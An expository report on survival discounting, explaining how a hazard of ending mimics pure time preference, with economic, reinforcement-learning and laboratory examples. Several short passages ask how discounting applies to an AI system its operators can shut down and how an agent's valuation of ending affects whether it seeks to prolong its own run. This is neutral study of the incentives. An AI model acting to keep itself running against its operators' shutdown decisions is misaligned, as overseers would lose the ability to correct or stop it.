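# Discounting as Survival Probability and Its Compatibility with Zero Pure Time Preference

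## Why a patient agent might still discount the future

Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. Governments discount when they compare the cost of a flood barrier today with the damage it will prevent in fifty years, and people discount when they take a smaller sum now over a larger one later. Discounting often reflects impatience, but an agent with no impatience can also have a good reason to discount, because it may not survive long enough to receive the benefit.

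An agent can have 10 units of benefit now or 20 units in 100 steps, where a step might be a day or a year. Units measure how much good the benefit does the agent, so 20 units are worth exactly twice as much as 10. The agent values a benefit equally whenever it arrives, so it would wait if it were sure of lasting 100 steps. But if it has only a 37 percent chance of lasting that long, and gets nothing if it ends sooner, waiting is worth 0.37 × 20, or 7.4 units on average, and the agent does better to take the 10. It should wait only if its chance of lasting 100 steps is greater than one half.

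An agent with no impatience might still pass up twice the benefit to have something sooner because it doubts the later benefit will arrive, and an observer could mistake that doubt for impatience. Halevy (2005) makes this point about people in *Diminishing Impatience*. An observer sees only the overall rate at which a person trades later for sooner, and that rate combines a preference for having things early with doubt about having them at all. Halevy's example is a choice between 100 dollars today and 110 dollars in a year. If every dollar matters equally to her, a person with no impatience should take the 100 when she thinks the chance of collecting the 110 is below about 91 percent. Her doubt need not be about her own death, since Halevy treats an uncertain lifetime as a metaphor that also covers broken promises and rewards that disappear before anyone can claim them.

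### The basic terms

*Pure time preference* means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later, not because it might never come. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, isolate it by comparing two lives that are identical except that one starts now and the other starts later. Any difference in their weight is pure time preference. At a rate of 2 percent a year, a life that starts 35 years from now counts for about half as much as one that starts today. A *patient agent* has zero pure time preference, so a benefit that does arrive at step 100 counts for as much as the same benefit at step 0.

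Each step of delay multiplies a benefit's weight by the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, a benefit's weight is 0.9 at one step away and 0.81 at two. Economists more often quote a discount rate, which expresses the same information as a percentage. A rate of 2 percent a year corresponds to a yearly factor of 1/1.02, or about 0.98.

The *hazard*, or hazard rate, is the chance that the process ends in the next step, given that it has lasted until now. The *survival function* is the probability, seen from the start, that the process is still running at a given time. If the hazard is 10 percent at every step, the survival function falls from 1 to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. Seen from the start, the chance of ending in exactly the third step is 8.1 percent, because the process must first survive two steps, but the hazard once it reaches the third step is still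 10 percent.

*Survival discounting* weights later benefits only by the probability of surviving to receive them. In these small examples, it produces the same weights (0.9, 0.81, 0.729) as impatience. In the opening example, a hazard of 1 percent per step gives the agent a 37 percent chance of reaching step 100. An immortal but impatient agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would give the 20 units the same weight and make the same choice.

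### Impatience, growing wealth and doubt

Economists once distinguished these motives more carefully than their standard model does. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces the subject to the Scottish economist John Rae, who in 1834 listed the uncertainty of life and the appeal of immediate pleasure among the things that keep people from saving. As evidence of the first, Rae wrote that "sailors and soldiers are prodigals" and that inhabitants of the West Indies and New Orleans also spent freely, but lived economically after moving to the healthy parts of Europe. In 1937, Paul Samuelson proposed a model that combined all such motives into a single discount rate. He called its form arbitrary and disclaimed any link to welfare, but the model was simple and economists adopted it almost at once. Frederick and colleagues want to restore the distinctions,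 so they use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty, and "time preference" only for the preference for having utility, or well-being, sooner.

A patient agent might also discount future goods because people are getting richer, a reason that involves neither impatience nor uncertainty. If people will be richer in thirty years, an extra pound will do less for them than it does for someone today. The agent therefore discounts goods but still gives future well-being its full weight. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, derives the usual formula, the Ramsey equation r = δ + ηg, where r is the discount rate on consumption, δ is the rate of pure time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as people get richer. If consumption per person grows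 by 2 percent a year and η is 1, growth adds two percentage points to the discount rate.

The wealth term can also turn negative. Chichilnisky and colleagues point out that unmanaged climate change could leave later generations very poor, in which case goods would deserve more weight in the future than now. In the economist Irving Fisher's framework, one can separate impatience from the effect of wealth by considering a person whose consumption is the same in both periods. If that person prefers the earlier period, growing wealth cannot be the reason, though doubt about the future could be.

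The British government puts a separate number on each reason. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), guidance for officials who appraise public projects, sets a discount rate of 3.5 percent a year for the first 30 years. The last column of the table below shows how much a benefit 30 years away would count if each reason were the only one for discounting.

| Reason | Rate per year | Weight after 30 years |
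|---|---|---|
| Impatience | 0.5% | 0.86 |
| Doubt ("catastrophic risk") | 1.0% | 0.74 |
| Growing wealth | 2.0% | 0.55 |
| All together | 3.5% | 0.36 |

For effects on health and lifespan, the guidance drops the wealth term and uses a rate of 1.5 percent, on the grounds that an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. Uncertainty accounts for two thirds of that rate.

However, the 1 percent covers more than the risk that society will end. It also allows for natural disasters that would disrupt a project without ending society, and it includes a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with national income. HM Treasury's terminology can also mislead, because it calls the sum of impatience and catastrophic risk "time preference", though most of that sum is an allowance for risk. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*,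 similarly objects that economists use "pure rate of time preference" even when time merely stands in for something else, such as the growing chance that a policy will make no difference. This report counts only impatience as pure time preference.

### The case for zero

The basic argument for a zero rate of pure time preference is that a benefit's date is no reason to count it less. Greaves observes that it is hard to see how the value of curing a headache could depend on the year, with the sufferer and her circumstances held fixed. Henry Sidgwick and Frank Ramsey took this view, and many economists and philosophers still do.

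Greaves adds an argument from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else would be affected. The later life seems plainly the better outcome, since it is better for Sarah and worse for no one. Yet a planner with positive pure time preference may have to rank it lower, because the discount for a century of delay can outweigh the small improvement.

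Applied to the past, the same discount formula makes deaths long ago count as worse than deaths today, which is absurd. Discounting only the future avoids this, but then judgments shift as time passes. Greaves imagines a man, Ben, who discounts future pleasures by 60 percent a day and weighs past and present ones equally. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. By Wednesday he counts both days equally and wishes he had chosen the two, as he could have predicted on Monday. This regret is awkward, though Greaves thinks it is arguably less bad than making a plan that one already expects to abandon.

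The right rate for impatience is still disputed in practice. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, recommends keeping it at 0.5 percent, while noting that some views of welfare require zero and that good evidence on what society prefers is scarce. The research centre CETEx had urged zero in its response to that review, because any higher figure favours present generations over later ones. These disputes concern how to weigh different people's lives. The moral case against impatience is weaker for one agent arranging its own future, since taking its pleasures early does not obviously wrong anybody. Calling such an agent patient describes how it weighs benefits and need not imply praise.

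Zero pure time preference can also require people today to save a large share of their income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) works through a simple economy in which capital earns 5 percent a year. With zero pure time preference and η at 1.5, the best plan is to save two thirds of all income. If pure time preference is 3 percent and everything else stays the same, the same formula gives about 27 percent. A yearly extinction risk of about 3 percent would lead a planner with no pure time preference to save that same share, because the risk lowers the weight of future well-being in the expected sum just as a discount rate does.

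### Sums that never end

An endless future raises a deeper problem. A stream of two units of well-being at every step is obviously better than a stream of one, but both undiscounted totals are infinite, so they cannot rank the streams. Other streams have no total at all. For example, if a gain of one unit is followed by a loss of one unit, and this repeats for ever, there is no total because the running sum keeps switching between one and zero.

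The trouble also affects planning, as in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to David Gale. An endless line of generations inherits one cake that never spoils. Each extra slice matters less to someone who already has plenty, so moving some cake from a generation with more to one with less improves any unequal division. But dividing a finite cake equally among infinitely many generations gives each of them nothing, which is the worst plan available, so no plan is best.

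Economists have a partial fix, the overtaking criterion, which compares running totals instead of final ones. One stream is at least as good as another if its running total is at least as high from some step on. This correctly ranks two units a step above one unit a step. But it can't rank some pairs, such as 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ... and 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, ..., because the stream with the higher running total changes at every step.

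Koopmans and Diamond showed that the difficulty arises even when value is not calculated by adding. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) proved that a few simple postulates about how to value consumption over an infinite future imply impatience, at least for broad classes of consumption programmes. One result in Diamond's *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965) is that a numerical measure of value cannot give all generations equal weight if it is both continuous and monotonic. A measure is continuous if streams that differ only slightly receive values that differ only slightly. It is monotonic if a stream that is better for at least one generation and worse for none receives a higher value.

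According to the replies that Greaves collects, this should not worry a patient agent much. Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed that a complete and impartial ranking of infinite streams is possible if one gives up the continuity condition. Partha Dasgupta noted that even if the theorems require a positive rate, it can be arbitrarily small, so they don't support 0.5 percent over a figure with a hundred zeros after the decimal point. Frederick and colleagues add that Koopmans presented the result only to show what certain assumptions entail, not to defend impatience.

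The theorems also assume that the future is certain to last forever. Chichilnisky and colleagues reject that assumption because humanity will eventually die out. Including a hazard, the probability of extinction at each step, makes the expected totals finite, as impatience would. With a hazard of 1 percent per step, a stream of one unit per step has an expected total of 100 units, and a stream of two units per step has an expected total of 200. The larger stream therefore ranks higher, as it should, without any preference for earlier dates. The infinities return if the hazard falls to zero.

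So far the two kinds of agent look interchangeable, but the examples have used a hazard that is known, constant and outside the agent's control. Exactly when does survival discounting lead to the same choices as impatience, and where do the choices differ once the risk changes or the agent can influence it? Which kind of discounting describes an AI system that its operators can shut down?

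## How a constant hazard produces exponential discounting

Suppose an agent faces the same hazard, h, at every step. While it survives, it receives a benefit of u₀ now, u₁ after one step, u₂ after two steps, and so on. To reach step t it must survive t steps, each with probability 1 − h, so its survival function is (1 − h)^t.

The agent wants the largest total it can get on average. It can't know the total in advance because it doesn't know how long it will last, but it can work out the average one step at a time. Step t brings u_t if the agent is still running and nothing if it has ended, which averages out at (1 − h)^t × u_t. Adding up the steps gives:

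expected total = u₀ + (1 − h)u₁ + (1 − h)²u₂ + (1 − h)³u₃ + ...

An immortal but impatient agent with discount factor γ values the same stream at u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + γ³u₃ + ... If γ equals 1 − h, the two sums are the same term by term, so the two agents rank all streams in the same order. The ranking stays the same if the risk also strikes before the benefit at step 0, because this multiplies every weight by another factor of 1 − h.

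The weights fall by the same proportion at every step, which is what *exponential* discounting means. This happens because a constant hazard doesn't depend on how long the agent has already survived. An agent that has lasted 50 steps has the same chance of lasting another 100 as it had of lasting 100 at the start. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* that only a constant hazard has this property. A constant hazard also makes the agent time-consistent. If the agent now prefers 20 units at step 150 to 10 units at step 50, it will still prefer to wait when it gets to step 50, because the relative discount depends only on the 100-step gap.

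Economists often let time run continuously instead of in steps. In a very short interval dt, the agent loses a fraction h·dt of its remaining survival probability. The only function that starts at 1 and shrinks in this way is e^(−ht). At low hazards, the stepwise and continuous forms nearly agree. For example, a hazard of 1 percent per step corresponds to a continuous rate of 1.005 percent.

In the continuous form, an agent that is both mortal and impatient discounts at the sum of the two rates. If its rate of pure time preference is δ, it multiplies a benefit at time t by e^(−δt) for impatience and by e^(−ht) for the risk of ending, which gives e^(−(δ+h)t). This is why the British Treasury can add its allowance for catastrophic risk to its allowance for impatience. (In discrete steps the factors multiply, so rates of 1 and 2 percent combine to 2.98 percent.) As in Halevy's example, an observer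 sees only the total and can't tell how much of it is impatience.

In the opening example, an agent chooses between 10 units now and 20 units in 100 steps. The table shows how a patient agent's choice depends on its hazard.

| Hazard per step | Chance of reaching step 100 | Value now of the later 20 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 2.7 | Take 10 now |
| 1% | 37% | 7.3 | Take 10 now |
| 0.69% | 50% | 10.0 | Indifferent |
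| 0.5% | 61% | 12.1 | Wait |
| 0.1% | 90% | 18.1 | Wait |

The switch occurs where (1 − h)^100 equals one half, at a hazard of about 0.69 percent per step. An agent with some impatience will wait only if the hazard is lower. If its pure time preference is 0.3 percent per step, it switches at a hazard of about 0.39 percent, because it waits only when the two rates add up to less than about 0.69 percent.

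### Adding an end state to a decision problem

So far the agent has chosen between fixed streams of benefits. The match also holds when each choice affects which choices are available later. The standard model of such problems is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, and in each state the agent picks an action. The state and the action determine the reward at that step and the probability of each next state. A *policy* assigns an action to every state.

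A machine earns 1 unit per step at its present site. It could move to a site where it would earn 1.2 units per step, but the move takes one step, during which it earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., which comes to 10. The better site is worth 12 on arrival, or 10.8 after discounting for the step spent moving, so the machine should move.

We get the same values if we replace the discount with an end state that gives no reward and has no way out. At every step the machine has a 10 percent chance of falling into it, and every other transition becomes 0.9 times as likely as before. A machine that stays will run for 10 steps on average and earn 10 units. A machine that moves has a 90 percent chance of arriving, after which it can expect 10 further steps at 1.2 units each, so moving is again worth 10.8. If the rate is 20 percent instead, staying is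 worth 5 and moving 4.8 under either the discount or the hazard, so the machine should stay.

The numbers agree because both calculations use the same equation. With discounting, the value of a state is the reward now plus γ times the average value of the next state. With an end state, the process continues with probability γ and otherwise ends with value zero, which gives the same sum. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that the values match for every policy from every starting point, so the two problems rank all policies in the same order.

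Researchers use several names for this construction. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a zero-reward "absorbing" state, so called because nothing leaves it. *A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration* (2018) uses the term "cemetery" node and suggests that a process might end because someone cancels a contract or kills the agent.

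The idea goes back to Shapley (1953), whose *Stochastic Games* introduced games in which two players move from state to state and one player's gain is always the other's loss. Course notes by Kalogiannis (2021), *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, set out the original model, in which every pair of moves has some positive chance of ending the game and there is no discounting. If that chance is never below s and no single payoff is larger than M, a player's expected total can't exceed M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + ..., or M/s. With payoffs of at most 5 and a stopping chance of at least 2 percent, the limit is 250.

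Later theorists usually replace the stopping chance with a discount rate. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2019) remark in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* that one can interpret this rate as either the players' impatience or the probability that the game stops after each stage. Single-agent decision problems are a special case of these games in which the other player has no real choices.

Fedus and colleagues note that the discount factor helps learning algorithms converge, and that researchers often tune it like any other setting. A discount factor of 0.99 in an AI system therefore doesn't imply that anyone expects the system to face a 1 percent risk per step.

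### The assumptions behind the match

Shapley let the chance of stopping vary with the state and the players' moves. Ordinary discounting corresponds to the special case in which it is the same everywhere. The derivation above relies on that condition and on three others:

- The hazard is fixed, so nothing the agent does can change it.
- Benefits add across steps.
- The agent is neutral about the length of its life, in the sense that it cares only about the average total and not about how widely the total might vary.
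- The agent's choices do not affect anything it values after the end.

Exponential weights also require a constant hazard that the agent knows. If the hazard varies on a known schedule, the agent can still weight each benefit by its chance of surviving that long, but the weights no longer fall at a steady rate.

### When choices change the hazard

Suppose an agent must pick one of two jobs and keep it for life. The safe job pays 1 unit per step with a hazard of 1 percent, and the dangerous job pays 1.5 units per step with a hazard of 2 percent. The agent can expect to last 100 steps in the safe job and 50 in the dangerous one. The safe job is therefore worth 100 units and the dangerous job 75, so a patient agent takes the safe job.

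An immortal, impatient agent would take the dangerous job whatever its discount factor, because that job pays more at every step, so no single discount factor can reproduce the patient agent's choice. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* notes that, in general, a constant factor may be inaccurate when termination depends on states or actions. Using a factor of 0.99 for the safe job and 0.98 for the dangerous one would restore the match. But the weight of a benefit would then depend on how the agent earns it as well as on how long it waits, and impatience concerns only the wait.

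The derivation also assumes that the risk of ending is unrelated to the size of the benefits. For example, a mine might be equally likely to prosper, paying its owner 40 units at step 100, or to collapse before then, killing the owner and paying nothing. The correct value is 20, the average payment, because the owner is alive exactly when the mine pays. Survival discounting would multiply that average by the one-half chance of survival and wrongly give 10.

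### Benefits that do not add

Adding benefits across steps requires only that the good done on one day doesn't depend on what happened on another. A second meal on the same day can still be worth less than the first, since u_t measures how much good the day's consumption does and not the amount of food.

An agent that judged its life by its single best step would break this rule. If it received 10 units at step 0 and faced a hazard of 10 percent, another 10 units at step 1 would add 9 to the survival-weighted total, but the agent would gain nothing from them because its best step would still be worth 10. It might be perfectly patient, and it would still care about survival if something better lay ahead, but it could not value its future by weighting each step separately and adding up the results.

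### Risk aversion about the length of life

An agent can add up its benefits and still be risk-averse about the total. Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, shows that such an agent discounts the future at a higher rate than its hazard rate, even with no pure time preference.

The following example has two periods. The agent is sure to live through the first and has a 50 percent chance of living through the second. It can choose between two plans:

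| | First period | Second period, if alive | Total if it dies early | Total if it survives | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early plan | 36 | 28 | 36 | 64 | 50 |
| Late plan | 4 | 96 | 4 | 100 | 52 |

An agent that is neutral about the length of its life picks the late plan because its average is higher. Suppose instead that the agent values a life at the square root of its total, so that additional benefit counts for less in a life that already contains a lot. The early plan then gives 6 if the agent dies early and 8 if it survives, averaging 7. The late plan gives 2 or 10, averaging 6. This agent takes the early plan, although it isn't impatient. If it were certain to survive, it would choose the late plan, because 10 is more than 8.

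The late plan is unattractive because it can lead to a life that is both short and poor. Enjoying more benefits early partly insures the agent against dying young. In Bommier's model, the discount rate at any age is the hazard at that age times a multiplier. The multiplier is greater than 1 if the agent is averse to risk in its lifetime total and expects the rest of its life to be worth having, and it rises with that aversion. An agent that liked risk in its lifetime total would have a multiplier below 1 and would discount by less than its hazard.

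Bommier contrasts this with the usual approach, which the economist Menahem Yaari introduced in 1965. In that approach, the discount rate is the hazard plus the rate of pure time preference. Bommier calculates how far the discount rate of 30-year-old Americans would have fallen between 1937 and 1960 if it had started at 4 percent a year and only mortality had declined. On Yaari's approach, it would have fallen by about 0.25 percentage points, to 3.75 percent. If the original 4 percent came entirely from mortality and risk aversion, it would have fallen by 1.7 or 1.9 points, depending on the form of the risk aversion.

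Longer lives don't always make such people more patient, however. A lower risk of death at 30 reduces their discount rate at 30, but a lower risk at 60 raises their discount rate at 30, because dying at 30 then means losing more years. After 1960, mortality at 30 fell only slightly while life expectancy kept growing, and in Bommier's calculation the discount rate rose slightly.

It is hard to tell from behaviour which account is right, because Bommier proves that if everyone faces the same pattern of mortality, risk aversion can imitate any positive rate of pure time preference as closely as one likes. Evidence therefore has to come from people whose risks differ. Two American studies, by Emily Lawrance in 1991 and by John Warner and Saul Pleeter in 2001, found higher discount rates among groups that also tend to die younger, such as people with less education. The gaps in discount rates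 were much larger than the gaps in mortality, as one would expect from Bommier's model. But these groups also differ in ways unrelated to mortality, including how easily they can borrow, so the evidence is only suggestive. Bommier also notes that the usual approach could fit the findings if pure time preference varied with people's health.

A patient agent's discount rate can therefore exceed the hazard. Someone who discounts at 4 percent and faces a 1 percent risk of death might have 3 percent pure impatience, or might have none and be averse to the risk of a short life. Bommier (2006), in *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice*, adds that discounting caused by this aversion can still be roughly exponential, so its shape may not reveal the cause.

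### What the agent values after the end

Survival discounting applies only to benefits that the agent must be alive to receive. Suppose the 20 units in the opening example would go to the agent's children in 100 steps, whether or not the agent was still alive, and the agent cared about its children's benefits as much as its own. It should then give the 20 units full weight whatever the hazard, so it should wait. Bommier excludes such cases by assuming that people do not care about consumption after their death.

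A related question is how good or bad it is for the agent to have ended. The calculations above gave every step after the end a value of zero. Suppose instead that each such step is worth e, which is positive if the agent regards having ended as better than a step with no benefit, and negative if it regards it as worse. Over a long but limited span of time, a plan is then worth:

(survival-weighted benefits) + e × (expected number of steps after the end)

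If the hazard is fixed and the agent's choices don't affect e, the second term is the same for every plan. It therefore drops out of the comparison, and the agent can choose well without deciding how bad it would be to end. Bommier notes the equivalent result for people on Yaari's approach. If they can't affect their mortality, adding the same amount to the value of every year of life doesn't change their preferred pattern of consumption.

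The constant matters when the agent can control the hazard. In the example of the two jobs, each step of running is worth e less than before, compared with having ended. The safe job is then worth 100 × (1 − e) and the dangerous job 50 × (1.5 − e). If e is zero, the safe job is worth 100 and the dangerous one 75. If e is −1, they are worth 200 and 125. The jobs are worth the same when e is 0.5, and above that the agent should take the dangerous one. If both jobs had carried a hazard of 1 percent, the better-paid job would have been worth 50 units more whatever the value of e.

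A single penalty for ending gives a patient agent no reason to prolong its life if the future is endless and the hazard never falls below some positive level. The agent is then certain to end at some point, so it will receive the penalty exactly once whatever it does, and it gains nothing by receiving it later. Such an agent has a reason to prolong its life only if the steps it spends running are worth more than the steps after the end.

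Engineers face this issue when they train simulated robots. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) study agents whose actions affect their chance of continuing. They prove that adding a constant to the reward at every step adds that constant times a survival probability to the agent's objective. In one experiment, they trained a simulated human body with 90 muscles to walk with little effort. Excessive force on a joint, for example, lowered the probability of continuing. The reward at each step was 1 minus the effort. Without the added 1, every step would have had a negative reward and ending would have had a reward of zero, so the best policy would have been to end as soon as possible. The added 1 made continuing worthwhile. The same choice of zero point affects whether AIXI, a mathematical model of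 an ideal learning agent, would seek or avoid its own death.

### Random endings and shrinking payoffs in the laboratory

Economists rely on the match between hazard and discounting when they run experiments on infinitely repeated games. No experiment can go on forever, so since the late 1970s they have usually let play continue after each round with a fixed probability, which serves as the discount factor. In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, the effect of that probability on cooperation closely followed the theory. But such experiments can't show whether people would behave the same way if the game were certain to continue and the payoffs shrank.

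Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, compared the two directly. They recruited 192 students to play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Mutual cooperation paid 40 points each and mutual defection 20. If only one player defected, the defector got 48 points and the cooperator 12. Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile, because a player who defects today may lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. In theory, players can sustain cooperation if the discount factor is above 0.29. Fréchette and Yuksel set the factor at 0.75 and implemented it in four ways, each with a different group of students.

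| Method | How it worked | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random termination | 75% chance of another round after each round | 75% | 65% |
| Shrinking payoffs, then random termination | Four certain rounds with payoffs falling by a quarter each time, then a 75% chance of each further round | 53% | 47% |
| Random termination in blocks | As in random termination, but players learned only after each block of four rounds whether the game had ended | 61% | 41% |
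| Shrinking payoffs, then a final choice | Four certain rounds with payoffs falling by a quarter each time, then one choice standing in for the rest of the game | 68% | 57% (first four rounds) |

People responded to the incentives under every method. When Fréchette and Yuksel cut the reward for mutual cooperation to 24 points, so that a factor of 0.75 could no longer sustain it, cooperation in round 1 fell to between 18 and 25 percent in all four groups. With the original payoffs, though, students were more likely to cooperate in round 1 when the game might end at any moment than when it began with four certain rounds of shrinking payoffs, a statistically significant difference of 22 percentage points.

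At least part of the gap in cooperation may come from how long people expect to play together, or from when they learn that the game has ended, rather than from shrinking payoffs. The game with shrinking payoffs had an expected length of seven rounds instead of four. Cooperation in round 1 was also lower when termination came in blocks, even though payoffs in that version never shrank. Estimates of the students' strategies fit this explanation, since more students always defected when payoffs shrank and the interaction was likely to be long.

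In round 1, the version with a final choice looks closest to random termination, but the students seem to have cooperated for different reasons. Under the three methods with random termination, experienced players were 62 percentage points more likely to cooperate in round 5 if both players had cooperated in round 1 than if the other player had defected. With the final choice, the difference was only 3 points. These students had largely stopped rewarding earlier cooperation, and over the first four rounds they behaved much like people in a game with a known last round.

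All of this is consistent with the derivation. For risk-neutral players, each combination of strategies has the same value under discounting as under random termination, but a repeated game can have many stable combinations, including one in which everybody always defects. Fréchette and Yuksel point out that the theory doesn't predict which of them people will settle on. This coordination problem doesn't arise for a single agent choosing between streams of benefits.

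People may also fail to treat a constant hazard as constant. Under random termination, students were more likely to cooperate at the start of a game if the previous one had been long, although its length carried no information about the next. *How Long is Forever in the Laboratory?*, a Bank of Canada study comparing ways to run a monetary economy in the laboratory, notes that a randomly terminated game can last for an arbitrarily long time. But participants know that the session has to finish that day, so they might reasonably expect the chance of stopping to rise as the hours pass.

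Other experiments have found less of a difference. Fréchette and Yuksel cite a 1992 study by Rami Zwick and colleagues, in which bargaining under a risk of termination produced results quite similar to those of earlier experiments with shrinking payoffs. They also cite a test by Katerina Sherstyuk and colleagues of whether risk aversion affects behavior. Players in a randomly terminated game normally receive the sum of their payoffs, so risk aversion might change how much weight they give later rounds. Sherstyuk and colleagues instead paid some players only for the last round. With a 75 percent chance of continuing, each round is three quarters as likely to be the last as the round before it, so the weights still fall by a quarter each time, but players no longer receive a total that depends on how long the game lasts. Players behaved the same under both payment schemes. Risk aversion evidently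 made little difference at laboratory stakes, which are far smaller than the stakes in Bommier's argument about the length of a life.

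## Unknown and changing hazards

Suppose the agent knows its hazard is constant but thinks 0.5 percent and 1.5 percent per step are equally likely. The average is 1 percent, yet the agent has a better chance of lasting 100 steps than it would with a known hazard of 1 percent. Its chance is 61 percent with the lower hazard and 22 percent with the higher one, for an average of 41 percent, compared with 37 percent for the known hazard. Over 500 steps the relative difference is much larger, 4.1 percent against 0.7 percent, and nearly all of the 4.1 percent comes from the possibility that the hazard is low.

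The agent's estimate of its hazard also falls as it survives, even if the hazard itself stays the same. A high hazard would probably have ended the agent early, so lasting 100 steps is evidence that the hazard is low. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the hazard is 0.5 percent rises from 50 to 73 percent, and the expected hazard falls from 1 percent to 0.77 percent.

### Sozou's hyperbola

In *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates* (1998), Peter Sozou extended this reasoning to a whole range of possible hazards. Fedus and colleagues restate the derivation. The agent has no pure time preference and faces a constant hazard λ that it doesn't know. Its prior, meaning its belief before it has any evidence, is an exponential distribution with mean k, so it thinks low hazards are more likely than high ones. For any given λ, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−λt). The agent's overall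 chance is the average of these, weighted by the prior:

S(t) = ∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This curve is a hyperbola. It initially falls at the rate k, like the exponential curve for a known hazard of k, but then falls at a slower rate.

To find what the agent should believe after surviving to time t, we multiply the prior by e^(−λt) and rescale it. The result is another exponential distribution, whose mean, k/(1 + kt), is the agent's expected hazard at time t. The table shows the case where k is 1 percent a year.

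| Year | Survival, known hazard of 1% | Survival, unknown hazard averaging 1% | Expected hazard on reaching that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 0.91% |
| 100 | 37% | 50% | 0.50% |
| 300 | 5% | 25% | 0.25% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 9% | 0.09% |

Whether an agent knows its hazard hardly matters over ten years, but an agent that doesn't know gives a benefit a thousand years away about 2,000 times as much weight as one that does. In the opening example, an agent with a known hazard of 1 percent chose 10 units now over 20 units in 100 steps. If the hazard is unknown but averages 1 percent, the later 20 units are worth 10 now, so the agent is indifferent.

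Other priors give different survival curves. For example, if the agent thinks every hazard between 0 and 2 percent is equally likely, its chance of survival is 43 percent at year 100 and 5 percent at year 1,000. Any uncertainty about a constant hazard puts the survival curve above the exponential curve for the average hazard, but only some priors produce a hyperbola. Sozou's hyperbola falls so slowly that an endless stream of equal benefits has an infinite expected total.

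### Diminishing impatience without a change of mind

The hyperbola interested Sozou because psychologists had found similar curves in experiments on humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons. Fedus and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a stranger who offers a million dollars today or 1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the million today, but if the offer were a million in 365 days or 1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day. Economists call this *diminishing impatience*, meaning that a given delay matters less the further off it is.

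Diminishing impatience implies inconsistency if a hyperbolic discount curve describes a taste for having things early, but not if it describes doubt about whether a reward will come. Many researchers have taken it as a sign of inconsistency. They reason that if people prefer to wait for the later reward when both are a year away, but not when the first is available immediately, they can be expected to abandon their plan to wait when the year is up.

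Suppose two agents both use the weights 1/(1 + kt), with k at 1 percent a year. One is immortal and has a hyperbolic taste for early benefits. The other is patient but doesn't know its hazard. They face the following choices:

| Options | Date of choice | Agent with hyperbolic taste | Patient agent with unknown hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units in year 0 or 16 in year 100 | Year 0 | Takes 10 (16 is worth 8) | Takes 10 (16 is worth 8) |
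| 10 units in year 100 or 16 in year 200 | Year 0 | Plans to wait (5 against 5.3) | Plans to wait (5 against 5.3) |
| 10 units in year 100 or 16 in year 200 | Year 100 | Takes 10 (16 is worth 8) | Waits (16 is worth 10.7) |

In year 0 the two agents make the same choices, and both show diminishing impatience. In year 100 the first agent applies the same discount curve again, starting from that year. A delay of 100 years halves the value of the 16 units, as it would have in year 0, so the agent abandons its plan. The second agent has survived 100 years and therefore lowers its expected hazard to 0.5 percent. Its chance of surviving another 100 years is now two thirds instead of one half, so it waits as planned.

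The second agent has no reason to depart from its plan because the plan for year 100 applied only if the agent survived until then. When it made the plan, it took into account what surviving that long would show about the hazard.

### Halevy's two theorems

Halevy proved that this holds in general. In the 1950s Robert Strotz had shown that a person who is certain to live is time-consistent only if she discounts exponentially. Halevy adds mortality to Strotz's problem, in which a person decides how quickly to use up a fixed stock of wealth. At time t, she gives well-being at a later time s the weight

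[S(s) / S(t)] × ρ(s − t)

The first factor is her chance of surviving to s, given that she has reached t. The second, ρ, is her pure time preference, which depends only on the length of the delay. S(t) is the same for every later date, so it can't affect how she ranks her options, and S(s) was already part of her original plan. Any change of mind must therefore come from ρ. She keeps to her plan only if ρ falls by the same proportion over intervals of equal length, however far away they are, and only an exponential function does this.

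Under Halevy's first theorem, someone who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule is time-consistent if and only if her pure time preference is exponential. This holds for any pattern of mortality, including a rising, falling or unknown hazard. An agent with zero pure time preference always meets this condition, because a constant weight is an exponential with a rate of zero. The theorem assumes that she maximises an expected sum and that her choices can't affect her hazard.

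The second theorem concerns how impatient such a person appears. Her overall discount rate at time t is δ + h(t), where δ is her rate of pure time preference and h(t) is the hazard she expects given what she knows. Since δ is constant, she shows diminishing impatience if and only if h(t) falls over time. Because h(t) depends on what she knows, it can fall through learning alone, as it does for Sozou's agent.

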